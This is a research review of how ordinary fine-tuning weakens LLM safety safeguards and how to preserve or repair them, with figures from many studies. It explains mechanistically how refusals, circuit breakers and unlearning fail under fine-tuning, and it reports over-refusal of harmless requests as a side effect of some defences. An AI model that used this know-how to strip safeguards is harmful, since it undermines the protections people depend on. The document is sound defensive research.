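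The rounds do increasing damage because the first one moves the model away from the minimum of the safety loss. After that, the gradient term is no longer zero. When all ten rounds point the same way, the tenth raises the loss by 0.095, nineteen times as much as the first, although the update is the same size. A company that tested its small update only on a fresh copy of the original model would greatly underestimate the damage the same update does to a model others have already fine-tuned.

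## Is the safeguard erased or only disconnected from the output?

When a fine-tuned model starts answering harmful requests, its attack success rate doesn't show whether training erased the safeguard from the weights or left it there but no longer controlling what the model writes. The difference matters for repairing the model, because a few examples might reconnect an intact safeguard, whereas an erased one would need its full training again.

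### A hundred harmless examples

The most detailed evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested refusal training rather than circuit breakers or RMU. They made three safer versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one with 256 extra safety examples, one with about 10,000, and one with direct preference optimisation. None answered any harmful request from HEx-PHI. They then fully fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples, in about 25 weight updates, and the attack success rate rose to 85.7%, 59.6% and 67.0%, respectively. Two safer versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 0% to 72.4% and 67.5%.

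On the StrongREJECT requests, the larger set of safety examples had raised Llama's share of safe responses from 44.8% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%. Harsh training settings may explain some of this drop. The learning rate was 0.00005, two and a half times the default used by Kim and colleagues, who found that gentler settings preserved refusals better.

Choosing the harmless examples carefully helped only a little. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples with two published methods for finding gradient conflict and trained on the 100 with the lowest scores. After training on random examples, the three starting models (the unmodified Llama and the versions with 256 and 10,000 safety examples) answered 63% to 83% of harmful requests. They answered 53% to 55% when the examples were chosen with He and colleagues' method, and 62% to 71% with Guan and colleagues'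 method. With the latter, one model answered more harmful requests than it did after training on random examples.

Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict worsens the damage but isn't necessary for it. Their test is weaker than it looks because neither ranking measures conflict with refusals. The first compares each example only with harmful answers, and the second mostly reflects the size of an example's gradient.

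### What changed inside the model

To find where the damage occurred, Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher information for refusals. For each weight matrix and each of 100 harmful requests, they calculated g, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. They then averaged over the requests:

F = average of g gᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F, which they call sharpness, measures how strongly a small step in the most sensitive direction affects the probability of refusal. They also measured sharpness for correct answers to 100 science questions.

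The extra refusal training had reduced safety sharpness about a hundredfold across most of the network. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. After fine-tuning on the science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in that matrix. Guo and colleagues interpret this as damage to a narrow route near the output that connects the model's recognition of harm to a refusal.

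The rise could also be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. If the model gives a word probability p, the error signal at the output is 1 − p. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the signal grows from 0.1 to 0.8. F uses the square of the signal, which grows 64-fold. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to have a larger F on refusals, whatever made it stop. This wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same time, so where F rose is more informative than how much it rose.

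Guo and colleagues next decoded the activation at each layer into word scores, a technique called the logit lens. At the position where the answer begins, they computed

margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

In the safer model, the margin was positive near the output. After fine-tuning, it never became positive, because the compliance signal was now stronger than the remaining refusal signal.

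The logit lens only observes the model, so they also intervened. They ran the safe and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request and copied the safe model's activation at one layer into the fine-tuned model. They scored the result as

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying it in the other direction made the safe model's margin negative.

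This shows that the last layer's activation controls the choice, but it gives little evidence about where the damage began. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activation and converts it to word scores, so copying that activation replaces almost everything that determines the first word. A change made in any earlier layer would show up there too. Copying a middle layer's activation had less effect, but this is also hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues replaced the activation at one token position, while the later layers also use activations from the rest of the prompt.

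Benign fine-tuning appears to change more than the end of the network. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The harmfulness of a request stayed readable at the end of the request, but a safety signal just before the answer weakened in models that refused less. These models began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. This is a correlation, so the weaker signal may not have caused the lost refusals.

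### How easily refusals come back

If the safeguard is only disconnected, a small repair should restore it. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and that fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They also tried a repair that needs no training, starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000.

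The fixed phrase is weak evidence that the safeguard survived, because any model trained on enough English text will tend to follow an apology with a refusal. But the phrase had a larger effect in the model with more safety training, which suggests that some of that training remained. The ten-example repair is also weak evidence, because refusing may simply be easy to learn. Ten examples might work almost as well on a model with no earlier safety training, so the fair control is to train such a model on the same Alpaca data and the same ten examples. The tests of general ability after the repair used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so they might not show whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

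Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, looked for surviving safeguards in models with much more extensive later training. They began with two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning. One, based on Llama-3-8B, gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in the AdvBench test set. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut this to 1%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%.

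Li, Si and colleagues then deleted neurons that were important for reasoning but not for safe answers. This made harmful answers clearly less common, whereas deleting 20% of neurons at random made no difference. They conclude that reasoning had masked the model's safety mechanisms. Their procedure somewhat favoured that result, because they chose how many neurons to delete based on scores on JailbreakBench, one of the two safety tests they reported. They also acknowledge that the R1 models weren't built on safety-trained ones, so it isn't clear that these models ever had a safeguard.

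The repair method SafeReAct is itself a representation-level fine-tune. It trains LoRA matrices to make the model's activations on harmful prompts match those of a version of the model with some neurons deleted, while a second loss term keeps activations on ordinary prompts unchanged. In OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model built on the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 43% to 0%. In a medical model based on Llama-3-8B, it fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. In a finance model, the share of harmful answers fell from 47% to 3%.

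These results show that specialised models can become safe again with little training, but they don't prove that all the restored safety was already in the model. Li, Si and colleagues computed the target activations from prompts that included a reminder not to produce harmful content, so SafeReAct may partly have taught the model to act as if that reminder were always present. They also didn't fine-tune the repaired models again to see whether the repair lasted.

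Circuit breakers served as a comparison. Applied after the reasoning training, they cut the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 33% to 2% in the Llama-based R1 model but left it almost unchanged in OpenThinker (43% to 41%). In the Qwen-based 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the rate rose slightly, from 45% to 47%. These results suggest that a developer can't count on a new circuit breaker working when it is added after reasoning training, but they don't show whether an existing one would survive that training.

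### Spurious forgetting and real forgetting

Research on factual knowledge offers a cleaner test of whether what a model learned has survived later training. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge to a task. The paper uses "spurious forgetting" to mean losing that ability while keeping the knowledge.

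In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the facts were still there, they retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when they did this within the first 150 updates, and 96% when they did it at the end of training on the new people. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them.

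Refusals are harder to test this way because they are so similar that a model can learn the general pattern from a few examples. Zheng and colleagues found that training on ten refusals restored about 99% of safe behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they had removed that behaviour with data designed to weaken it, so the result is only indirect evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

A model can first lose access to knowledge and later lose the knowledge itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new ones whose answers resembled only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then slowly declined. Early updates had moved the activations for all the old facts in the same direction, which hid the facts but mostly preserved the activations'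 positions relative to one another. Later, this shared shift shrank, while changes specific to individual facts built up and gradually erased those facts.

Safety could be lost in a similar way, with a quick shift from refusing to answering and then a slower loss of what the model learned. Guo and colleagues suggest two such stages because longer training also damaged general ability. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, using MMLU to measure general ability. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

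| Starting model and fine-tuning method | ASR after 100 examples | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Unmodified, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| 256 safety examples, full | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| 256 safety examples, LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.5% | 64.5% |
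| 10,000 safety examples, full | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| 10,000 safety examples, LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Full fine-tuning broke refusals within the first 100 examples, and another 4,900 made little difference. MMLU accuracy kept falling until it was close to guessing. This fits a quick loss of refusals followed by a slower loss of knowledge, but the two stages overlap. After 100 examples, the Llama models had already lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU, while the Qwen models had lost only 3 to 5.

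General forgetting can't explain why the LoRA models answered harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, they answered 31% to 59% of these requests but had kept nearly all of their MMLU accuracy.

Even after the longest full fine-tuning, fifty safety examples restored refusals, while MMLU accuracy barely changed (30.6% to 32.7% in the model with 256 safety examples). The refusals were therefore easier to restore than general ability. The general knowledge may still have been there, though, since refusal examples aren't designed to restore it. A repair set of multiple-choice questions on other subjects would test this better.

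### Guard models that stopped telling harm from harmlessness

A study of guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model, may point towards erasure. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them through LoRA on 2,000 Alpaca examples. (This is a different Hossain from the one who led TamperBench.) They measured how well the last layer separated harmful prompts from benign ones:

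separation = distance between the two groups' average activations / sum of the two groups' spreads

In Granite Guardian, a model with about 2 billion parameters, separation fell from 0.68 to 0, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%. The model didn't comply with these prompts either; all its outputs were ambiguous. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues think guard models are fragile because they represent harm in only a few directions, which makes them efficient classifiers but leaves no backup if those directions are disrupted.

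The other two models don't show the same collapse. WildGuard's refusals dropped from 35% to 5%, but its separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, which looks more like disconnection than erasure. LlamaGuard-3's separation fell from 0.62 to 0.47, while its refusals rose from 5% to 15%. Each refusal rate comes from only 20 harmful prompts, so that rise is two prompts. A keyword search identified the refusals, a method that suits chatbots better than classifiers. Even before fine-tuning, it labeled 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs ambiguous.

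Granite Guardian is the best candidate for a safeguard that harmless training erased. But its last layer had also lost all measured resemblance to the original model's, and its outputs were incoherent, so the model may have broken down generally. Testing it on unrelated tasks would help settle this. The separation score covers only the last layer, so earlier layers might still have distinguished harmful prompts.

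### What this implies for circuit breakers and RMU

In a refusal-trained model, the safeguard is a link between recognising harm and refusing, and fine-tuning may break that link. Circuit breakers and RMU, which are representation-level methods, leave most of the model's dangerous knowledge in place but prevent it from reaching the output in a usable form. For these methods, the danger is that fine-tuning will reconnect that knowledge to the output.

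If harmless fine-tuning mainly changed the last layers, circuit breakers should survive it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues set their targets at layers 10 and 20 of 32 and changed no weights above layer 20. Changes near the output would leave the activations for harmful text rerouted, so the later layers would still receive vectors they couldn't use. Those layers could learn to use the vectors, but a customer's harmless data provides no training signal for this because it contains no harmful text.

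Rerouting gave little protection in TamperBench, which is evidence against this prediction, although the benchmark's high learning rates may have damaged layers that ordinary training leaves alone. The premise is also doubtful. Layers 10 and 20 lie about 31% and 63% of the way through Llama-3, inside the range where Cao and colleagues saw safe and unsafe fine-tunes begin to differ. Zheng and colleagues trace the loss of old tasks to small changes in the lowest layers that grow as they pass through later ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that safety training, unlike every other kind of training it examined, mostly alters features in earlier layers. These findings may be compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, because damage that begins in early layers can have its clearest effect at the end of the network.

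RMU fits the idea of a reopened route better, because it leaves the layers above its target unchanged. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) found that the later layers of fine-tuned models, including unlearned ones, can still process activations from the model's earlier version. This would explain why fine-tuning on ten examples, or on a set of mathematics problems, could restore so much hazardous knowledge. It would also explain why classifiers trained on an unlearned model's activations found so little of that knowledge before the fine-tuning. The classifiers could detect only what reached the activations, and a safeguard that cuts the route early would hide knowledge stored in the weights of later layers.

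An alternative is to remove the weights that produce harmful answers instead of redirecting their input. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed roughly one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000, choosing those that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusals, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer, so pruning had done more than make them refuse. These tests don't show whether the change would survive harmless fine-tuning. Deliberately training the models to give harmful answers largely restored their ability to do so, which suggests that pruning hadn't erased the underlying knowledge.

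### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could find out how a circuit breaker fails by combining layers from before and after harmless fine-tuning. The starting point would be a circuit-broken Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on ordinary data until its protection weakened. The researcher would split both versions above layer 20 and build two hybrids:

| Layers 0 to 20 | Layers 21 to 31 | If this hybrid gives harmful answers |
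|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | The lower layers again produce activations that the old upper layers can use, so the old route has reopened |
| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | The activations are still rerouted, but the upper layers have learned to work around them |

If both hybrids gave harmful answers, either change would be enough by itself, and if neither did, the failure would require both. Swapping whole layers affects every token position, so the test avoids the main weakness of Guo and colleagues' patching experiment. Measuring the angle between new and original activations at layers 10 and 20 would check the result, because a reopened route should bring the activations back toward their original direction.

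Llama-3-8B-Instruct also has ordinary refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken separately. The researcher would therefore need to build the same hybrids from an undefended control to measure how much of the change came from lost refusals and how much from the circuit breaker.

The hybrids would show where the protection failed, but not whether any of it was left. To test that, the researcher could repeat the circuit-breaker training on the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuned control, then compare how many steps each needed to reach the same level of protection. If the first model needed 30 steps and the control needed 150, much of the original safeguard must have survived. If both needed 150, the harmless fine-tuning had left nothing that made the safeguard easier to restore.

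## Can a safeguard be preserved while the model is being fine-tuned?

A few safety examples can bring refusals back, but only if someone notices that they are gone. A company that controls the training could instead protect the safeguard while fine-tuning on the customer's data. Continual-learning researchers already have methods for protecting an earlier task while a model learns a new one. Alssum and colleagues adapted six of them to models with refusal training, and models trained with the best methods still refused almost every harmful request. They didn't test circuit breakers, RMU or any other representation-level safeguard, so applying their results to those methods is an inference.

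### How the methods work

Each method starts from the safety-trained model. In the formulas, L_task is the usual next-token loss on the customer's data.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes important weights harder to change. It minimises

L_task + (λ/2) × sum over weights of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θᵢ,safe is the value of weight i after safety training, Fᵢ is its Fisher information on the safety data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with an F of 100 adds a hundred times as much penalty as moving a weight with an F of 1 the same distance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who introduced EWC in 2017, modelled the penalty on how some of an animal's synapses strengthen when it learns a skill and then resist change during later learning. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the penalty statistically, as a bell-curve approximation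 to what the earlier data implies about the weights. The full version would need a number for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a language model, so in practice EWC uses one number per weight.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) constrains what the model computes rather than its weights. A frozen copy of the safe model processes the customer's examples too, and in Alssum and colleagues' version the loss is

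L_task + β × average of ‖h′ − h_safe‖² on the customer's data

where h′ and h_safe are the two models' last-layer activations. This requires no stored safety data.

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) stores some safety examples and uses them to correct updates. Let g be the gradient on the customer's data and g_safe the gradient on the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, the update would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM replaces g with

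g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

If g is (3, −1) and g_safe is (0, 2), their dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The correction removes the component of g that conflicts with g_safe and leaves the rest unchanged. Because it ignores curvature, it is guaranteed not to raise the safety loss only when steps are very small.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety examples along with the safe model's logits, the scores it gave to every possible next token. Its loss is

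L_task + λ × average of ‖z′ − z_safe‖² on the stored examples

where z′ and z_safe are the current and stored logits. Ordinary replay trains on the text of a stored refusal. The logits also record how likely the model thought every alternative was.

MagMax is a merging method applied after the fine-tuning. For each weight, it compares the values after safety training and after the later fine-tuning with the value in the base model. It keeps the larger change, multiplies it by a scaling factor and adds it to the base value. If safety training had moved a weight by 0.03 and the weight ended up 0.01 from its base value, MagMax would keep the 0.03 change.

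### Results on a refusal-trained model

Alssum and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three datasets: 5,000 GSM8K mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python exercises. The methods with a memory could reuse safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 examples for GSM8K. The table gives results after fine-tuning on harmless data, with ASR averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

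| Method | GSM8K: ASR | GSM8K: accuracy | SST2: ASR | SST2: accuracy | Python: ASR | Python: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
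| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The sixth method, Refresh Learning, combines replay with a brief unlearning step. It kept ASR at 0.2% or lower but lowered accuracy on SST2 by eight points.

Alssum and colleagues favour DER, mainly because it preserved safety better than A-GEM when they mixed harmful examples into the customer's data. On harmless data, A-GEM preserved safety about as well and lost slightly less accuracy. They say both methods lost under two points of accuracy, but on GSM8K DER lost 2.8 points and A-GEM lost 2.2. The test had only 500 problems, so differences of that size could be chance.

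A-GEM changes an update only when the update's gradient opposes the gradient for refusals, and that prevented nearly all the harm. This suggests that harmless data does damage in this model mostly by conflicting directly with refusals, which is further reason to doubt Guo and colleagues' conclusion that conflict isn't necessary.

DER also cut ASR in two other models fine-tuned on GSM8K, from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B, with little change in mathematics accuracy. LwF cut ASR to 12.5% and 11.1%, respectively, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.6%. The results table for these models doesn't show whether the training data was clean.

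### Why EWC did poorly and replay did well

EWC's penalty was too weak on GSM8K, where the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests, and too strong on Python, where the model lost more than half its accuracy. Alssum and colleagues point to the known difficulty of choosing a penalty that protects the old task but still lets the model learn the new one. The penalty may also protect the wrong weights.

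*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that Fisher information nearly vanishes when a model is confident. Fisher information is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it is 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. EWC may therefore give the least protection to the refusals a model has learned best. That would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that extra refusal training flattened the safety loss without making refusals last.

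Using one number per weight causes a different error. Suppose the safety loss depends only on the sum of two weights, with a curvature of 100 for each weight and 100 for the pair. Raising both by 0.1 increases the loss by 2, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. EWC's penalty, with λ at 1, is 1 in both cases, so it penalizes the damaging change too little and discourages a harmless one that the customer's task might need. That could produce the mixture of lost safety and lost accuracy in the table.

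Replay avoids both errors because it computes the safety loss at the current weights. If the model drifts in any direction that changes its answers to the stored requests, the loss rises and the next update counteracts the drift. EWC's importance scores apply only near the original weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also found EWC insufficient against safety drift. Filtering out the customer examples with the largest gradients worked better, though the gains on Llama-3.1 were modest.

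How much replay a model needs probably depends on how harsh the later training is. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), which studied reasoning rather than safety, replayed earlier text as 6.25% of each batch. This eliminated the loss of reasoning ability under gentle training but only reduced it under harsher training. Replay may still be possible without the original data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), text generated by the model itself was enough to preserve earlier skills, and matching the model's output probabilities on that text worked slightly better than training on the words alone.

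### The cost in refused requests

Replaying refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Alssum and colleagues measured this only when 10% of the customer data was harmful. In their GSM8K test, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. The plain model's rate is low partly because it refused very few requests of any kind.

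In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared three versions of replay and measured how often the resulting models refused harmless requests. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code, German news summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. During each stage they replayed the same 500 safety examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. One version trained on the stored text, another on the original model's logits, and a third on both. The table shows averages over three task orders. The last column gives the share of requests refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous.

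| Model and method | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, plain | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, stored text | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, stored logits | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, plain | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama, stored text | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama, stored logits | 4.9% | 74.9% |
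| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Using stored logits kept each model close to its original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the difficult harmless ones. Using stored text made both models safer than before, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the customer's tasks were similar under every method, so they did not reveal these refusals. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replay examples reduced Mistral's refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 points in two task orders, while ASR rose by 1 to 6 points.

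Training on stored text may also replace a safeguard instead of preserving it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found the direction in Llama's activations that best separated harmful from harmless requests, then removed it. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after replay with logits, but only 6% after replay with text. Refusals after text replay seem to have had a different internal basis, although the direction might have moved to another layer.

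### What a representation-level safeguard would need

Replaying refusals is a poor way to protect a circuit breaker. The model could keep refusing plain requests while its activations on harmful text drifted back to where they were before rerouting and its protection against jailbreaks faded.

DER could be adapted by storing the safeguarded model's activations as well as its text. For circuit breakers in Llama-3-8B, those would be the activations at layers 10 and 20 while the model processes harmful answers:

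L_task + λ × average of ‖h′ − h_safe‖² on stored harmful text

Storing two activations per token takes 8,192 numbers, about a sixteenth as many as storing Llama-3's logits. A looser constraint would be to keep applying the original rerouting loss to the stored text, which would let activations move as long as they stayed at a right angle to their old direction. RMU would be simpler still. Its target is the same vector for every hazardous text, so the company would need to store only that vector and the texts.

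LwF looks least suitable as it stands, because it matches activations only on the customer's data. If that data is mathematics problems, a circuit-broken model and the original model have nearly the same activations on it, so a model that had lost its circuit breaker entirely could still have a low LwF penalty. Matching activations on harmful text as well would fix this, but LwF would lose its main convenience, which is that it needs only the customer's data.

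EWC would need importance scores based on activations, such as the average squared change in h′ per unit change in each weight. Those scores wouldn't vanish when the model was confident about its output, but they would still leave out interactions between weights. A-GEM could take g_safe from the rerouting loss, but that loss has no gradient until an activation turns back to within 90 degrees of its original direction, so A-GEM would start correcting only then. Merging by keeping the largest change to each weight is risky for safeguards that make small changes, since a customer's larger changes to the same weights would replace them.

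There seems to be no direct test of any of these combinations. The nearest evidence comes from Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, who constrained activations in refusal-trained models during harmless fine-tuning. Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in how far each activation extends along the refusal direction r, adding up

|r · h′ − r · h_safe|

over all layers and answer tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples, and measured ASR across plain requests and jailbreaks. It reached 61.2% after plain fine-tuning and 28.8% with the penalty. Since the direction drifted fastest early in training, they also tried a stronger penalty in the first epochs followed by ordinary training, which lowered ASR to 20.5%. Adding 1,000 safety examples brought it to 12.9%, while the examples alone gave 35.3%. None of these versions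 reduced accuracy on the reasoning task.

The penalty did less on Llama-3-8B, where it lowered ASR only from 71.3% to 62.7%, or to 37.9% with the stronger start. Adding safety examples then cut it to 9.2%, but adding them to SWAT, a rival method that doesn't penalise changes in activations, cut it to 11.0%, so much of the protection in that model probably came from the examples. Preserving the refusal direction doesn't guarantee safety. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral models, replay with logits kept that direction almost intact (a cosine of 0.976 with the original), yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests, while the model with a cosine of 0.718 answered 1.0%.

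### When protection makes the damage worse

Some defences against deliberate tampering do harm when the fine-tuning data is benign. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several of these defences on benign medical and financial data, starting from a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.5%.

| Method | ASR after medical data | ASR after financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14% | 81% |
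| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |

Vaccine trains the model to withstand drift by disturbing its activations, using the gradient of the training loss to choose the disturbance. The paper attributes the 99% to this gradient pushing activations toward harmful behaviour when the data contains no harmful examples. SAP chooses its disturbances with a classifier trained on harmful examples. This classifier never responds to harmless data, so the direction of the disturbances becomes arbitrary.

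RepNoise is a representation-level safeguard, so its results are especially relevant here. It was four points safer than plain fine-tuning on medical data but 7.5 points less safe on financial data, which is little evidence of durability.

The paper's own remedy has two parts. The first searches during fine-tuning for disturbances that move the model's outputs away from those of a frozen safe copy, and trains the model to keep its outputs close despite them. The second, RepAnchor, penalises changes to activations in the layers that drift most. Together they kept ASR at 2.0% after fine-tuning on financial data and 4.0% after medical data, and a model fine-tuned on code scored higher than with plain fine-tuning (0.780 against 0.720). These combined figures don't show how much the activation penalty contributed.

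The paper attributes the collapse to the output rather than the model's representations, because a measure of overall similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.988. That inference is doubtful, since large components that hardly change can hide changes in small ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that activations kept a cosine above 0.96 during fine-tuning, but the cosine between their sparse feature vectors fell as low as 0.557. A company that stored target activations for a circuit breaker would face the same problem, because a small total error could still include errors in the components the safeguard depends on.

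### Anchoring the last step

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, argue against defending a model with constraints inside the network, because training can get around them. They trained a model on harmful examples while penalising the distance its weights moved. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%, although the distance barely changed. Harmless training on film reviews moved the weights more than twice as far. A penalty on activations across all layers failed in the same way.

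Their alternative, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), uses the squared-distance penalty on stored harmful requests, but only at the last layer and the final token of each request. The model computes its first word from this activation, so no later layer can undo the constraint. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 5.7% of requests on average, compared with 70.7% without SBR, and task accuracy was the same. Using eight stored requests added about 7% to training time, and using one was nearly as effective. Anchoring an earlier layer didn't work. The harmful response rate was 76.8% with the anchor at layer 2 and 55.9% with it at layer 30 of 32.

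Anchors that hold a circuit breaker's activations in place at layers 10 and 20 might last much longer under harmless fine-tuning than this suggests. They would leave 11 layers unconstrained, and training could change those layers to work around the anchors. Lu, Sha and colleagues trained on harmful answers, which directly reward such a workaround, but harmless data does not. SBR would need changes to protect a circuit breaker. It anchors the point where an answer begins, but circuit breakers are meant to work even after a harmful answer has started, so the stored activations would have to come from tokens throughout harmful answers.

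SBR's effect on harmless requests is uncertain too. Its anchors lay far from the activations for film reviews, but film reviews don't sound dangerous. OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless prompts do sound dangerous, would be a better test. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) constrains the output even more directly, by regularising the scores of words typical of refusals. That could preserve refusals, but it may not preserve a circuit breaker, which doesn't rely on those words.

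### Repairing the weights afterwards

A company can also leave the customer's training alone and edit the finished model. SafeLoRA starts from V, the difference between a weight matrix before and after the model's original alignment training. It forms the matrix

P = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and replaces the customer's update ΔW with PΔW in any layer where the two differ too much in direction. This keeps the part of the update that lies in directions the alignment training used. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their fine-tuned Llama models, ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting it didn't help Mistral. A possible weakness is that P ignores sign. An update that reversed the alignment training would lie in the same directions as one that reinforced it, so SafeLoRA could let it through.

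Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, edit individual neurons. They build an extra-safe reference model by extending the change that safety training made, find the neurons most important for safe answers, and copy them into the layers of the customer's model where those neurons have changed most. They tested this only on fine-tuning data that included harmful examples. In the mildest case, with 1% harmful examples, the share of harmful responses from Llama-3-8B fell from 34.2% to 8.1% with no loss of accuracy on film reviews. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that brief retraining on a single safety example can fully restore refusals, which suggests that weight editing should be compared with an alternative that needs very little data and training.

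RMU might allow an especially simple repair, because it changes only three layers. After fine-tuning, a company could copy those layers back from the safeguarded model. Changes to earlier layers would still alter the input to the restored ones, and the model might do worse at the customer's task, but testing this repair would require no further training.

### Who can use these methods

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can use all of these methods because it has the safe model and the safety data, and it chooses the loss. It can also keep hazardous text for replay without showing it to customers, and test each finished model for harmful answers and needless refusals before hosting it.

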